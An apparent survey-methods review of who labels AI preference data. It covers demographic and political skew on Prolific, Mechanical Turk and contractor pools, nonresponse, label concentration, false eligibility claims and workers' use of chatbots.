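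Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found that opt-in samples were about half as accurate as panels recruited by probability sampling. The Ipsos figures could therefore be wrong by several points in either direction. People who join online panels presumably spend more time online than the public does, so the real gap in AI experience between Prolific participants and the public may be even wider. On the other hand, if some Ipsos respondents agreed with statements without reading them, the survey would overstate both support for a ban and the number of people who believe that sentient AI exists.

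### Political skew among people of the same age

Cohen and colleagues give a more direct measure of politics, because they used the 2020 ANES as their benchmark. They surveyed 1,758 people in the spring and early summer of 2021. They recruited some through Mechanical Turk, Prolific and the CloudResearch Toolkit, which admits only Mechanical Turk workers who have passed its quality checks. They recruited the rest through Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics, which draw on market research panels.

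The researchers sought out older participants and compared the samples statistically at age 48, with education held constant, so the youth of the platforms' users can't explain the results. Prolific participants were still more liberal than ANES respondents and more likely to be Democrats. So were both groups of Mechanical Turk workers, and the three crowdsourced samples did not differ detectably from one another. Each had only about 200 people, so the study could have missed modest differences, but it provides no evidence that a developer who moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific would have found a more politically typical workforce.

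The panel samples also leaned Democratic, though the evidence for Qualtrics was borderline. They did not reliably differ from the ANES in ideology. If the panels behind the Ipsos sample were similar, the ideology comparison (2.83 against 3.14) is probably a fair guide to how far left of the public Prolific participants were. Comparing party identification with the same panels would have understated Prolific's surplus of Democrats.

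Prolific's election polls are less useful for measuring the political skew of its participant pool. Pollsters usually weight their samples before publishing, so a poll can be accurate even when most of its respondents lean one way. Measuring the skew would require the party mix before weighting, which a headline lead doesn't reveal. A Prolific poll conducted on October 21 and 22, 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, found Democrats ahead by about 11 points. Two years earlier, *New poll puts Harris in front as early votes pour in* (Gordon, 2024) reported a three-point lead for Kamala Harris, but Donald Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points. That error is in the direction a liberal skew would produce, but many other pollsters also underestimated Trump that year.

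### Representativeness and response quality across nine samples

Developers choosing a platform may find it hard to get both a representative sample and careful answers. Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,053 people from nine sources for *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*. They measured how well each sample matched the population in demographics and attitudes, and how valid its responses were, based on respondents' attentiveness, honesty, speed and dropout rate. Samples with demographic quotas tended to be more representative, even on attitudes the quotas did not cover, but their responses were often less valid.

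The following details come from a summary of the paper on researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. The team ran an identical survey on every source between June 2022 and November 2023, using each platform's usual quotas and pay. The survey included seven attention checks, a task that required effort and a question about honesty. The researchers scored representativeness by adding up each sample's deviations from the 2020 ANES. That benchmark was two to three years old when the survey ran, so some of the deviation may reflect real changes in opinion.

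The samples fell into three groups by response validity. Prolific was in the top group with Connect, a newer platform where CloudResearch maintains its own participants. The CloudResearch Toolkit and Forthright, a survey panel, were in the middle group. Lucid and Mechanical Turk without any filters were in the bottom group.

Lucid and Forthright came closest to the ANES. Cohen and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the paper, report that Prolific and both CloudResearch services had better data but were less representative than Lucid. Unfiltered Mechanical Turk did badly on both measures.

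*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) points to the same weakness in Mechanical Turk responses. Participants gave their opinion on investment in green energy twice in the same survey, and their two answers were much less closely related on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, CloudResearch or the other two sources. This instability is a particular concern for preference labels, since a developer who collects each judgment only once can't tell whether the worker would repeat it.

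Stagnaro and colleagues suggest phone use as one possible cause of the trade-off. About 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright took the survey on a mobile device, compared with fewer than 10% elsewhere, and people on phones may be more distracted. Reading two long chatbot responses side by side is hard on a small screen, so a labeling project might well require a computer. That rule would exclude most of the respondents who made those two samples representative, unless they switched devices. Survey experience is another possible cause, because frequent survey-takers gave more valid responses and were concentrated in the less representative samples.

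Quotas don't seem to make respondents careless. Prolific and Connect each supplied one sample with quotas and one without, and all four were in the top group for validity. Lucid's weaker responses more likely come from the people its panels supply, or the devices they use, than from the quotas.

Keeping only participants who passed two simple attention checks at the start raised the average validity score from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the weakest samples. The samples remained about as representative as before. Stricter filtering reduced representativeness more, especially on Lucid.

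All nine samples were less accurate for Republicans, and they matched the ANES especially poorly on gun control. So Prolific's political quotas can correct the number of Republicans in a sample without making their views typical.

The team also repeated two well-known experiments. In the first, some people answered a question about government spending on "welfare" and others about spending on the poor. The wording changed the answers in every sample, as it had in earlier research, but only the more representative samples showed that the effect varied with party, race and age. Weighting the other samples recovered the average effect, even on unfiltered Mechanical Turk, but not the differences between groups. The second experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. The result was the same in every sample and did not differ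 between demographic groups, so using a skewed sample did not distort it.

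## Surveys of the people who labeled preference data

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published surveys of people they had hired as labelers, rather than of a platform's workers in general. Most of the labelers who answered had degrees, and very few were 65 or older. The surveys were small, and none of the published results cover party, ideology or religious practice. The results also count each person once, although some labelers did many times as much work as others.

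### Disclosures from 2020 to 2022

In 2020 OpenAI reported that it had trained models to summarize Reddit posts. It found labelers through Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, put them through paid training, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with its researchers. Twenty-one of them answered an optional, anonymous survey. Of those, 62% were women, 86% had a degree, and nobody was 60 or older; 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The response rate is unknown because OpenAI didn't say how many people received the survey. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 labelers in the project's data, but some of them may not have been working on it when the survey went out.

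For InstructGPT, OpenAI again recruited through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the company could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria. It wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many kinds of people, so it selected candidates partly by asking which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Of about 40 contractors, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree. Among respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

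The 53% of InstructGPT labelers who identified as Southeast Asian were answering a question about ethnicity, but Chalkidis writes that they were based in Southeast Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian.

Google surveyed the people who worked on LaMDA, a chatbot it described in 2022. LaMDA's safety raters marked single responses as safe or unsafe instead of choosing between two, so their judgments are not strictly preference labels, though Google trained the model on them for a similar purpose. A vendor supplied 116 raters in the United States, and Google says it made a special effort to include a representative set of voices. The effort shows much more in the raters' race than in their education. Of the raters, 27% were Black (about twice the national share), 15% were Hispanic and 41% were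 white, while 77% had a college degree, counting two-year degrees. A separate group, which included Google employees and volunteers, held the conversations used to train the model, and 91% of them had degrees. Google acknowledged that its workers might not reflect the chatbot's users, but it did not compare them with the national population.

Anthropic divided the workers on its 2022 project into two groups. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters badge mostly did red-teaming, trying to provoke a model into harmful responses. Bai and colleagues report answers from 28 select workers and 115 of the others. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) also reports a survey of 115 red-team workers, and its counts match those of Bai and colleagues in almost every category.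 The two papers evidently describe the same survey, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Women | Degree | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization labelers, 2020 | 21 | unknown | 62% | 86% | – |
| InstructGPT contractors, 2022 | 19 | about 48% | 44% | 89% | 74% |
| LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | 116 | not published | 46% | 77% | 45% |
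| Anthropic select workers, 2022 | 28 | about 90% | 46% | 71% | 46% |
| Anthropic red team, 2022 | 115 | 35% | 52% | 64% | 25% |

Graduates are a large majority in every row, but age varies much more. Nearly three quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, compared with a quarter of Anthropic's red team, so the common picture of crowdworkers as young doesn't fit every labeling project.

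### Anthropic's red team

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 workers in the United States (307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork) made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Each attack was a conversation in which the worker saw two responses at every turn and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used the choices from attacks on one of its models as reversed preference labels, to train a reward model that gave harmful responses lower scores.

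None of the 115 survey respondents was aged 18 to 24, and almost three quarters were 35 or older. Only two were 65 or older, although that age group makes up about a fifth of American adults. The Masters badge, which favored long-time users, probably explains the absence of young adults. The red team was much older than the samples of Mechanical Turk workers from 2010 and 2013.

About two thirds of respondents had a college degree (66% in the paper's text, 64% in its table), compared with 32.9% in the census figure that Ganguli and colleagues cite. The true gap may be a little smaller, because the census figure counts only bachelor's degrees and above, while respondents with two-year degrees could have chosen "college degree" rather than "some college" in the survey.

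White workers were overrepresented by at least 20 percentage points. Ganguli and colleagues describe the overrepresentation as slight, comparing 79% of respondents with 75.8% of the population. But the census figure includes most Hispanic Americans who identify as white, whereas the survey listed Hispanic and White as separate answers. Non-Hispanic white people made up about 59% of the population. Only one of the 115 respondents chose Hispanic, compared with about 19% of the population.

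### Labelers who did not answer

Roughly two thirds of the red team and half of the InstructGPT contractors did not answer their surveys. If they differed from those who did, the published percentages are wrong for the whole workforce. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, and AAPOR (2026), their American professional association, has a short course that applies survey methods to AI training data.

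Fourteen of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were under 35. The other 21 did not answer. Based on the survey alone, the share of all 40 contractors who were under 35 could be anywhere from 35%, if none of those 21 were, to 88%, if all of them were.

By the same calculation, anywhere from 23% to 87% of the red team's 324 workers could have had degrees. The low end is hard to believe. The red team would match the census figure only if about 33 (16%) of the 209 people who didn't answer had a degree. That is half the national rate, in a group that Anthropic recruited mainly from a platform where graduates were plentiful. So graduates were almost certainly overrepresented on the red team, though perhaps not at twice the national share. The survey is much less useful for detecting smaller differences. Women made up 52% of the respondents, but the whole workforce could easily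 have been 40% or 60% female if men and women differed moderately in how likely they were to answer.

The InstructGPT contractors also answered questions about the job. All 19 respondents were glad they had done it, and none disagreed that the pay was fair. OpenAI may have treated its contractors well, but people who disliked the work may also have ignored the survey. That would skew the satisfaction results more than the demographic ones, since there's no particular reason to think unhappy contractors were older or less educated than happy ones.

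Anthropic's select group is the exception, since almost all of its members answered the survey. Their daily contact with the researchers probably helped. A developer with a small, stable workforce could expect similar cooperation.

### No questions on politics or religion

The published results for the five groups do not include political party, ideology, religious affiliation or attendance at religious services. The older surveys found some of the largest differences between Mechanical Turk workers and the public on these traits. The closest information is in the table for the people who held conversations with LaMDA, which lists 2% as Jewish under ethnicity.

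Ganguli and colleagues modeled their questions on the US census, which doesn't ask about religion or politics. Respondents could decline any question, but none declined the one on sexual orientation, so these workers were willing to answer at least some personal questions anonymously. A company might still hesitate to ask people it pays about their religion or how they vote.

The politics of Anthropic's labelers can therefore only be inferred from surveys of Mechanical Turk as a whole. In the 2012 comparison, older Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal than other Americans their age, so the labelers' greater age does not suggest that they were conservative. Surveys of American workers are of little use for InstructGPT, because most of the contractors who answered were not American, and "Democrat" or "Republican" would poorly describe someone in Manila or Dhaka. Many Filipinos and Bangladeshis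 are religious, so these labelers may have been more religious than American crowdworkers, but this is a guess, because English-speaking graduates who freelance online may not be typical of their countries.

### Share of workers and share of labels

A reward model learns from labels, so a worker who supplies a thousand has far more influence on it than one who supplies ten. A group's influence on training therefore depends on its share of the labels, but even a complete survey of workers' politics and religion would show only its share of the workers.

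About 50 of the red team's workers made 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with about 30 each for the other workers. Part of the difference came from pay, because Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some workers used a template that asked the model for an insulting word, changing the target and the word's first letter each time. This lets one person fill a noticeable part of a dataset with a single kind of attack.

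A standard formula expresses such concentration as a number of equally busy workers. It squares the total amount of work and divides the result by the sum of every worker's squared contribution:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of attacks worker $i$ made. If 50 people made 620 each and 274 made 30 each, the result is about 79, so the dataset's authorship was no more varied than if 79 people had each made an equal share of the attacks. The real figure is lower because the 50 busiest workers did not all make the same number.

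A balanced group of workers can produce an unbalanced dataset. In a hypothetical example, a developer hires ten Democrats and ten Republicans. Four of the 20 label 1,600 pairs each, while the other 16 label 100 each. Those four supply 80% of the 8,000 labels, and three of them happen to be Democrats.

| Party | Workers | Busy workers | Labels | Share of workers | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
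| Democrats | 10 | 3 | 5,500 | 50% | 69% |
| Republicans | 10 | 1 | 2,500 | 50% | 31% |

A survey of these workers would show an even political split, yet the Democrats supplied more than twice as many labels. This could happen by chance, even if Democrats were no keener on the work. If the four busiest workers were chosen at random, at least three would belong to the same party about 58% of the time. Chance would matter less with 50 busy workers instead of four, but a systematic link between a trait and working hours would still skew the labels. On Mechanical Turk in 2015, for example, workers without degrees tended to spend more hours on the site than graduates did.

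Ganguli and colleagues could not calculate label shares by age, race or education, because their survey was anonymous and they could not match answers to attacks. The two respondents aged 65 or older could have made about 3% of the attacks if both were among the busiest 50, or less than 0.2% if neither was.

The same problem affects Anthropic's select workers, despite their high response rate. About half of them came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, but the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. On average, each produced roughly four to six times as many as an Upwork freelancer. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the Mechanical Turk workers opting into more tasks and to payment per task, which encouraged quicker conversations. The published survey results combine the two platforms, so they don't show how many of the 13 women among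 the 28 respondents came from each. If everyone on the same platform had done equal work, the women would have supplied about 16% of the comparisons if all 13 came from Upwork and about 77% if all came from Mechanical Turk.

The project's labels about harm may come from an older set of people than its labels about helpfulness. The larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red-teaming, and none of the select workers who answered the survey was 55 or older. About 118,000 of the project's comparisons were about which response was more helpful, and about 44,000 came from red-teaming.

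OpenAI's summarization data are similarly concentrated. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) examines the part of the data that compares summaries by models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The ten busiest labelers made 23,299 of these comparisons, 61% of the total made by the 40 busiest. OpenAI's survey had 21 respondents and was anonymous, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the busiest labelers were among them.

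Developers can reduce the imbalance if they record who made each label. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) trained reward models on the judgments of the five people who made the most comparisons in the summarization data. It used 5,373 comparisons from each, the number made by the least active of the five, so that no one person would dominate. Developers could sample equally from demographic groups in the same way, but they would also need to know each labeler's group. Discarding labels also costs money. In the invented example, equalizing the parties would mean discarding 3,000 of the Democrats' 5,500 labels, and most of what remained would still come from four people.

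### What developers disclosed after 2022

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was most nervous about the bias of the human feedback raters, a remark AAPOR quotes in its course. In his August 2025 review, Chalkidis found no further information from OpenAI about its labelers for GPT-4 or later work. The best description he could give of the company's labelers was still the InstructGPT survey, which had 19 respondents.

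Academic and open datasets can come with more information about their labelers. The 2025 paper on the Community Alignment dataset gives the number of labelers, their countries, their pay and how unevenly they divided the conversations. The division of conversations shows that no one person dominated the data, and OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 demographic surveys don't include this information.

### Upwork freelancers

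OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller teams hired labelers on Upwork, so surveys of its freelancers might help fill the gaps. These freelancers are easier for outsiders to study than Mechanical Turk workers, because many have public profiles. In December 2017 the Finnish economic research institute ETLA listed every freelancer on the site who claimed to live in Finland and had earned at least a dollar. It invited all 207 to answer a questionnaire, and 58.9% did. ETLA therefore knew exactly who hadn't responded, which a researcher who posts a paid survey for anyone to take would not know.

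Most of the freelancers were translators, followed by designers and coders. They were typically under 30, lived in cities, and had a degree or were studying. About a third were immigrants or other nonnative speakers. They were similar in age and education to the InstructGPT contractors, but Finland had few freelancers on the site, and a developer looking for English-speaking labelers among its members worldwide might choose very different people. ETLA's summary of its main findings doesn't cover politics or religion.

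Upwork publishes its own surveys, but they cover a different population. Its *Freelance Forward 2022* (2022) used a sample of 3,000 professionals to estimate that 60 million Americans, or 39% of the workforce, had freelanced in the previous year. That figure includes people who found work without using any website, so the survey is weak evidence of who takes labeling jobs on Upwork. Even a good survey of the site's freelancers would not capture the effect of screening by clients, such as OpenAI's for InstructGPT.

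### Workers at AI-training contractors

Much of today's labeling goes through managed contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, reports the most detailed recent survey of these workers in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

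Among those who answered the relevant questions, 52% were women and 39% were men; 80% were white, 10% Hispanic and 8% Black. About a third (34%) reported a disability. That is far more than on Anthropic's red team, where 92% reported no difficulties, but the red team's survey asked about specific difficulties, such as with hearing or walking. In the union survey's interviews, several people said the work suited those who could not manage a conventional workplace because of illness, disability or caring for someone, which may help explain why disabled people seek it out.

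The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A quarter relied on public assistance, and more than half had at least one other job. The report's profile of them omits age, education, politics and religion.

The respondents to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* were volunteers. The organizers first tried out the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. They wrote in the invitation that the results would inform policy and support organizations trying to build worker power. Workers with complaints had more reason to respond than contented ones, and people who distrust unions may have chosen not to respond. The survey may therefore overstate hardship, and if the organizers had asked about politics, the answers would probably have been further left than those of the workforce as a whole.

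The sample also extends beyond preference labelers, since anyone who had done a US job involving data for AI systems in the previous six months could take part, including content moderators and search-result raters. Kirn Gill, a rater at Telus quoted in the report, compares two versions of Google's search results side by side, which is similar to preference labeling but not the same job as choosing between chatbot responses.

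Some of the working conditions in the report probably affect the share of labels each worker produces. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. One Mechanical Turk worker said that people left their computers on and started work at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared. People who can wait around or get up in the night will do more of the labeling than people with fixed hours or small children, whatever the makeup of the contractor's workforce. Suspensions keep others from working for weeks or months, and 31% of the respondents had been suspended.

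Contractors also recruit specialists for much higher pay. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), companies such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 look for coders, lawyers, investment bankers, journalists and other professionals, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. The article describes people who have lost corporate jobs, writers short of work, employees earning extra money in the evenings, and people with new advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. Such reporting doesn't show how many people from each group the companies hire or how much of the labeling each group does.

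When a task needs legal or medical knowledge, a developer has good reason to accept an education skew, but the skew may extend to tasks that don't need such knowledge. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought out experts in areas of biology, then gave nearly all of them the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees. If that is common, specialists are also judging tone, helpfulness and other qualities on which people without a degree might have different preferences.

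## Checks on whether workers' self-descriptions are true

Nearly all published figures on platform skew come from what workers say about themselves, and researchers almost never see a diploma or a voter registration. A worker may claim a trait to get into a paid task, click through a questionnaire without reading it, or use a connection that hides which country they are in. Software may also supply the answers. These errors can create a false skew or make a platform look more balanced than it is.

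### False claims to get into paid tasks

A 30-year-old has a reason to claim to be 65 when a task admits only people over 60, but not when it is open to everyone. Researchers can measure the effect of this incentive by asking people the same question twice, once when the answer has no consequences and once when it determines who gets paid, and counting the answers that change. They can also divide people at random and tell only one group which answer qualifies. If 10% of the uninformed group and 25% of the informed group claim the trait, about 15% of the informed group are probably lying, though the comparison can't show which ones.

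Chandler and Paolacci ran four studies on Mechanical Turk for *Lie for a Dime* (2017) and found that a substantial number of workers gave false information about themselves, including their demographics and the products they owned. Some had read the eligibility rule. Others inferred it from experience with similar studies or after being turned away from one, so keeping the rule secret only partly solves the problem. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) also documented false identities on the platform. They recommended asking about traits in one survey, when workers have no reason to lie, and inviting only those who qualify to a second.

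According to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, between 10% and 23% of participants in a paid survey about flu vaccination misled University of Pennsylvania researchers about their eligibility, and even small payments were enough to prompt lying. The rate of lying about religion or politics could be quite different.

Workers seem much more reliable when they have nothing to gain by lying. Early research on Mechanical Turk found that 99% of workers' demographic answers stayed the same over time. Careless clicking would not produce such consistency, though repeated lies could. This is reassuring about surveys like the one Berinsky and colleagues ran in 2010, which was open to anyone in the United States with a good approval record. Workers had a reason to lie about where they lived, but not about their party or religion.

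### Why scarce groups attract the most impostors

Even a low rate of lying can put many impostors in a sample of a rare group. Suppose that 5% of a platform's workers are very conservative and say so, and that 5% of the other workers falsely claim to be. If a task admits only workers who say they are very conservative, the honest claimants make up 5% of the platform's workers and the impostors 4.75% (0.95 × 5%), so about 49% of those who qualify are impostors.

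More generally, if a share $p$ of the pool has the trait and says so, and a share $f$ of everyone else claims it falsely, then

$$\text{impostor share} = \frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

| True share of the pool | Impostors if 5% of the rest lie | Impostors if 10% of the rest lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 15% | 22% | 36% |
| 5% | 49% | 66% |
| 1% | 83% | 91% |

About 15% of the workers Levay and colleagues surveyed in 2013 were Republicans, and about 2% of the red-team workers who answered Anthropic's survey were 65 or older. A developer who wants to correct a skew has to recruit more people from these small groups, where impostors do the most damage.

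Impostors also distort what a group seems to prefer. Suppose 70% of very conservative workers would choose the first of two answers about gun laws, compared with 40% of everyone else. If 49% of the workers recruited as very conservative are impostors who choose as everyone else does, about 55% of the recruits will pick the first answer, and the developer will see a gap of about 15 points instead of 30. Impostors might instead choose what they imagine a conservative would, which could exaggerate the gap.

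Party quotas don't correct for workers who misreport their party. A sample can have the right number of self-described Republicans, but if many of them are actually Democrats, the labels will still lean Democratic.

### What an identity check confirms

Prolific uses an outside company's tool to verify that each participant is a unique, real person, and runs more than 110 checks for poor responses and misuse of language models. Its description of these measures doesn't mention verifying participants' politics, religion or education. An identity document can confirm a date of birth, which should make it harder for participants to lie about their age, but it doesn't show how they vote.

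Checking that each account belongs to a different person is useful in itself, because one person with five accounts would count as five workers in a survey and could supply five people's share of the labels.

Amazon also ran identity checks, but the person who opened an account was not necessarily the one using it. In *The micro-task market for lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) suspected that some accounts opened with American credit cards belonged to people living outside the United States. Tasks reserved for Americans tended to pay better, so workers abroad had a reason to seek access to them.

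### Careless answers and hidden locations after 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed nonsensical answers in their Mechanical Turk surveys, and many suspected bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. That August, Ahler and colleagues surveyed 2,000 workers, admitting only those who were supposedly in the United States and had a good record. Everyone who took a test for automated activity passed it, but about a fifth of the responses came from suspicious internet addresses. These were abroad, appeared more than once, or were on blacklists that often include services for hiding a location. Of the 125 responses from visibly foreign addresses, about a third came from Venezuela.

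The survey also asked about rare traits. About 5.5% of respondents reported being deaf, 14.5 times the national rate. Ahler and colleagues classed people as probably insincere or inattentive if they gave at least two unlikely answers of this kind, such as having an artificial limb or belonging to a gang family. About 25% of the responses looked untrustworthy, either because they came from these people or because they came from suspicious addresses. By the summer of 2020, the share from suspicious addresses had roughly halved, but apparently insincere answers had more than tripled.

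Workers who hid their location could distort the political figures as well as the geographic ones. In another survey from August 2018, political scientists compared party identification with ideology. Among respondents with ordinary American IP addresses, the two had a correlation of 0.86, meaning nearly all the liberals were Democrats and nearly all the conservatives were Republicans. The correlation was 0.45 among respondents using servers that conceal a location. Many of them were probably guessing how an American would answer. A developer who trusted their profiles would count their labels as American opinion.

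Random clicking evens out the shares of each answer, so small groups look bigger than they are. Suppose 15% of a pool is Republican, but a quarter of the respondents click at random on Democrat, Republican or neither. The survey will then show about 20% Republicans, which understates the shortage. Some of the rise in the Republican share of Mechanical Turk samples by 2020 could therefore come from random clicking. It is unlikely to explain much of the 28% that Soprano and colleagues found, because they removed workers who failed their quality checks.

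The education skew is harder to attribute to inaccurate answers. If 32% of workers had degrees and a quarter of respondents answered yes or no at random, the survey would show about 37% with degrees, but two of the later samples showed 61%. The surplus of graduates also appeared in surveys from before 2018.

Restricting a survey to workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks improved the data considerably but excluded newcomers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than those on Mechanical Turk to pass attention checks and give meaningful answers. Each good respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk.

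### Workers who ask a chatbot

Workers can now use language models to submit careful-looking answers that aren't their own. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which software does the whole task, from partial mediation, in which a person consults a model while doing the task.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of workers' use of language models in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarize medical abstracts, which is tedious for people but easy for ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to tell older, human-written summaries from ChatGPT's, and applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It flagged 21 of them (46%) at the usual threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. Given the small sample, the true share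 could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of the summaries came from models. In a second experiment, they told some workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, which prevented copying. The estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. A 25-year-old was about seven percentage points more likely to use a model than a 65-year-old. Of the 31 workers with the strongest evidence of model use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

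Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, report that 34% of participants from a popular research platform had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) identifies the platform as Prolific and reports that fewer than 10% of the roughly 800 participants used models very often. Men, Republicans, Black participants, graduates and newer members were more likely to report using them. If Republicans are scarce and also use chatbots for more of their answers, counting them overstates how much Republican opinion is in the data.

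By 2025, Prolific and Mechanical Turk had diverged. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both that summer, with about 50 people on each. It flagged anyone who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using a language model, which came to 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The method can't prove that any particular answer came from a model, but misclassification can't easily explain a gap this large.

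Workers labeled Anthropic's 2022 dataset before ChatGPT's release that November, so the later rise in chatbot use doesn't cast doubt on the labels.

### How much of the work models do now

The best current estimate of AI use is far lower than those early figures. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 submissions by time. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. Some of the earlier estimates came from summarizing abstracts, a task that suits a chatbot, whereas these submissions came from more than 127,000 studies of many kinds.

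Over the whole period, however, 68% of the 408 participants had used ChatGPT on at least one study. In a separate survey of 2,500 people on Prolific, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. An indirect method, in which people reported how many statements on a list were true without saying which ones, raised the estimate only to 14%. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408, roughly 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes. Many may have forgotten a single exchange among hundreds of studies, or not counted it as help, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

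The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of the 408 also used other AI services that the researchers didn't observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

Preference labeling may be more exposed to AI assistance than the average suggests. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a limited set, as preference labeling does. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a detector for model-written text, released in May 2025, that covers only open-ended questions. Even when the instructions prohibited AI, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions that they approved or rejected.

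Of the 408 people, 21 made 64% of the assisted submissions. In a project like Anthropic's, where about 20 workers produced 80% of the data, one worker who always deferred to a chatbot could supply around 4% of the labels.

Full delegation seems rarer, though the evidence conflicts. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11–16% on Mechanical Turk as automated, but at most 1% anywhere else. Most flagged responses resembled those of old-fashioned bots, and differences in quality among human respondents were a much bigger problem. Prolific funded the study and supplied its detector, which outside researchers cannot examine. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood objecting to both Prolific's role and the lack of outside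 access to the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6–41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the participants who failed may be careless humans, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. Prolific added a check for automated behavior in February 2026, and Bradley, its chief executive, promises to pay researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. The check targets software acting alone, so it may miss a person who asks a chatbot which response to choose.

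### Labels without a demographic

When a worker submits a chatbot's choice as their own, the record still shows the worker's age, religion and party, but the label doesn't reflect the worker's views. A developer could recruit a balanced group, weight it to match the census, and still collect most of the labels from one model. This could reduce the influence of the workers' own skew, but it would replace it with any leanings the model has, which adjusting for demographics would not remove.

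Model-written answers would also make groups look more alike than they are. In simulations for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, these answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones, especially on sensitive questions about social groups.

Multiple-choice answers may also be unreliable. The participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones and privacy, and were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The researchers couldn't tell whether a model had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked without reading.

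## Whether measured traits explain the differences

Workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific differ from the public in traits such as age, education and politics. They may also differ from other people who share those traits. If liberal 30-year-old graduates on Mechanical Turk think much like those elsewhere, the platform just has too many of them, and a developer can recruit fewer or give their answers less weight. If they think differently, a sample could match the public on all of these traits and still misrepresent its views.

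The evidence so far suggests that measured traits account for much of the difference between workers and the public in political opinions, but little of the difference in churchgoing or attitudes to AI.

### Regression adjustment

The obvious test is to compare workers directly with similar people in a national sample, but researchers soon run out of people. Dividing 2,000 workers by five age bands, two sexes, two levels of education, three levels of income and three political affiliations makes 180 groups with an average of 11 workers each. Regression avoids this by assuming that each trait shifts the answer by a fixed amount. Researchers pool the two samples and fit an equation such as

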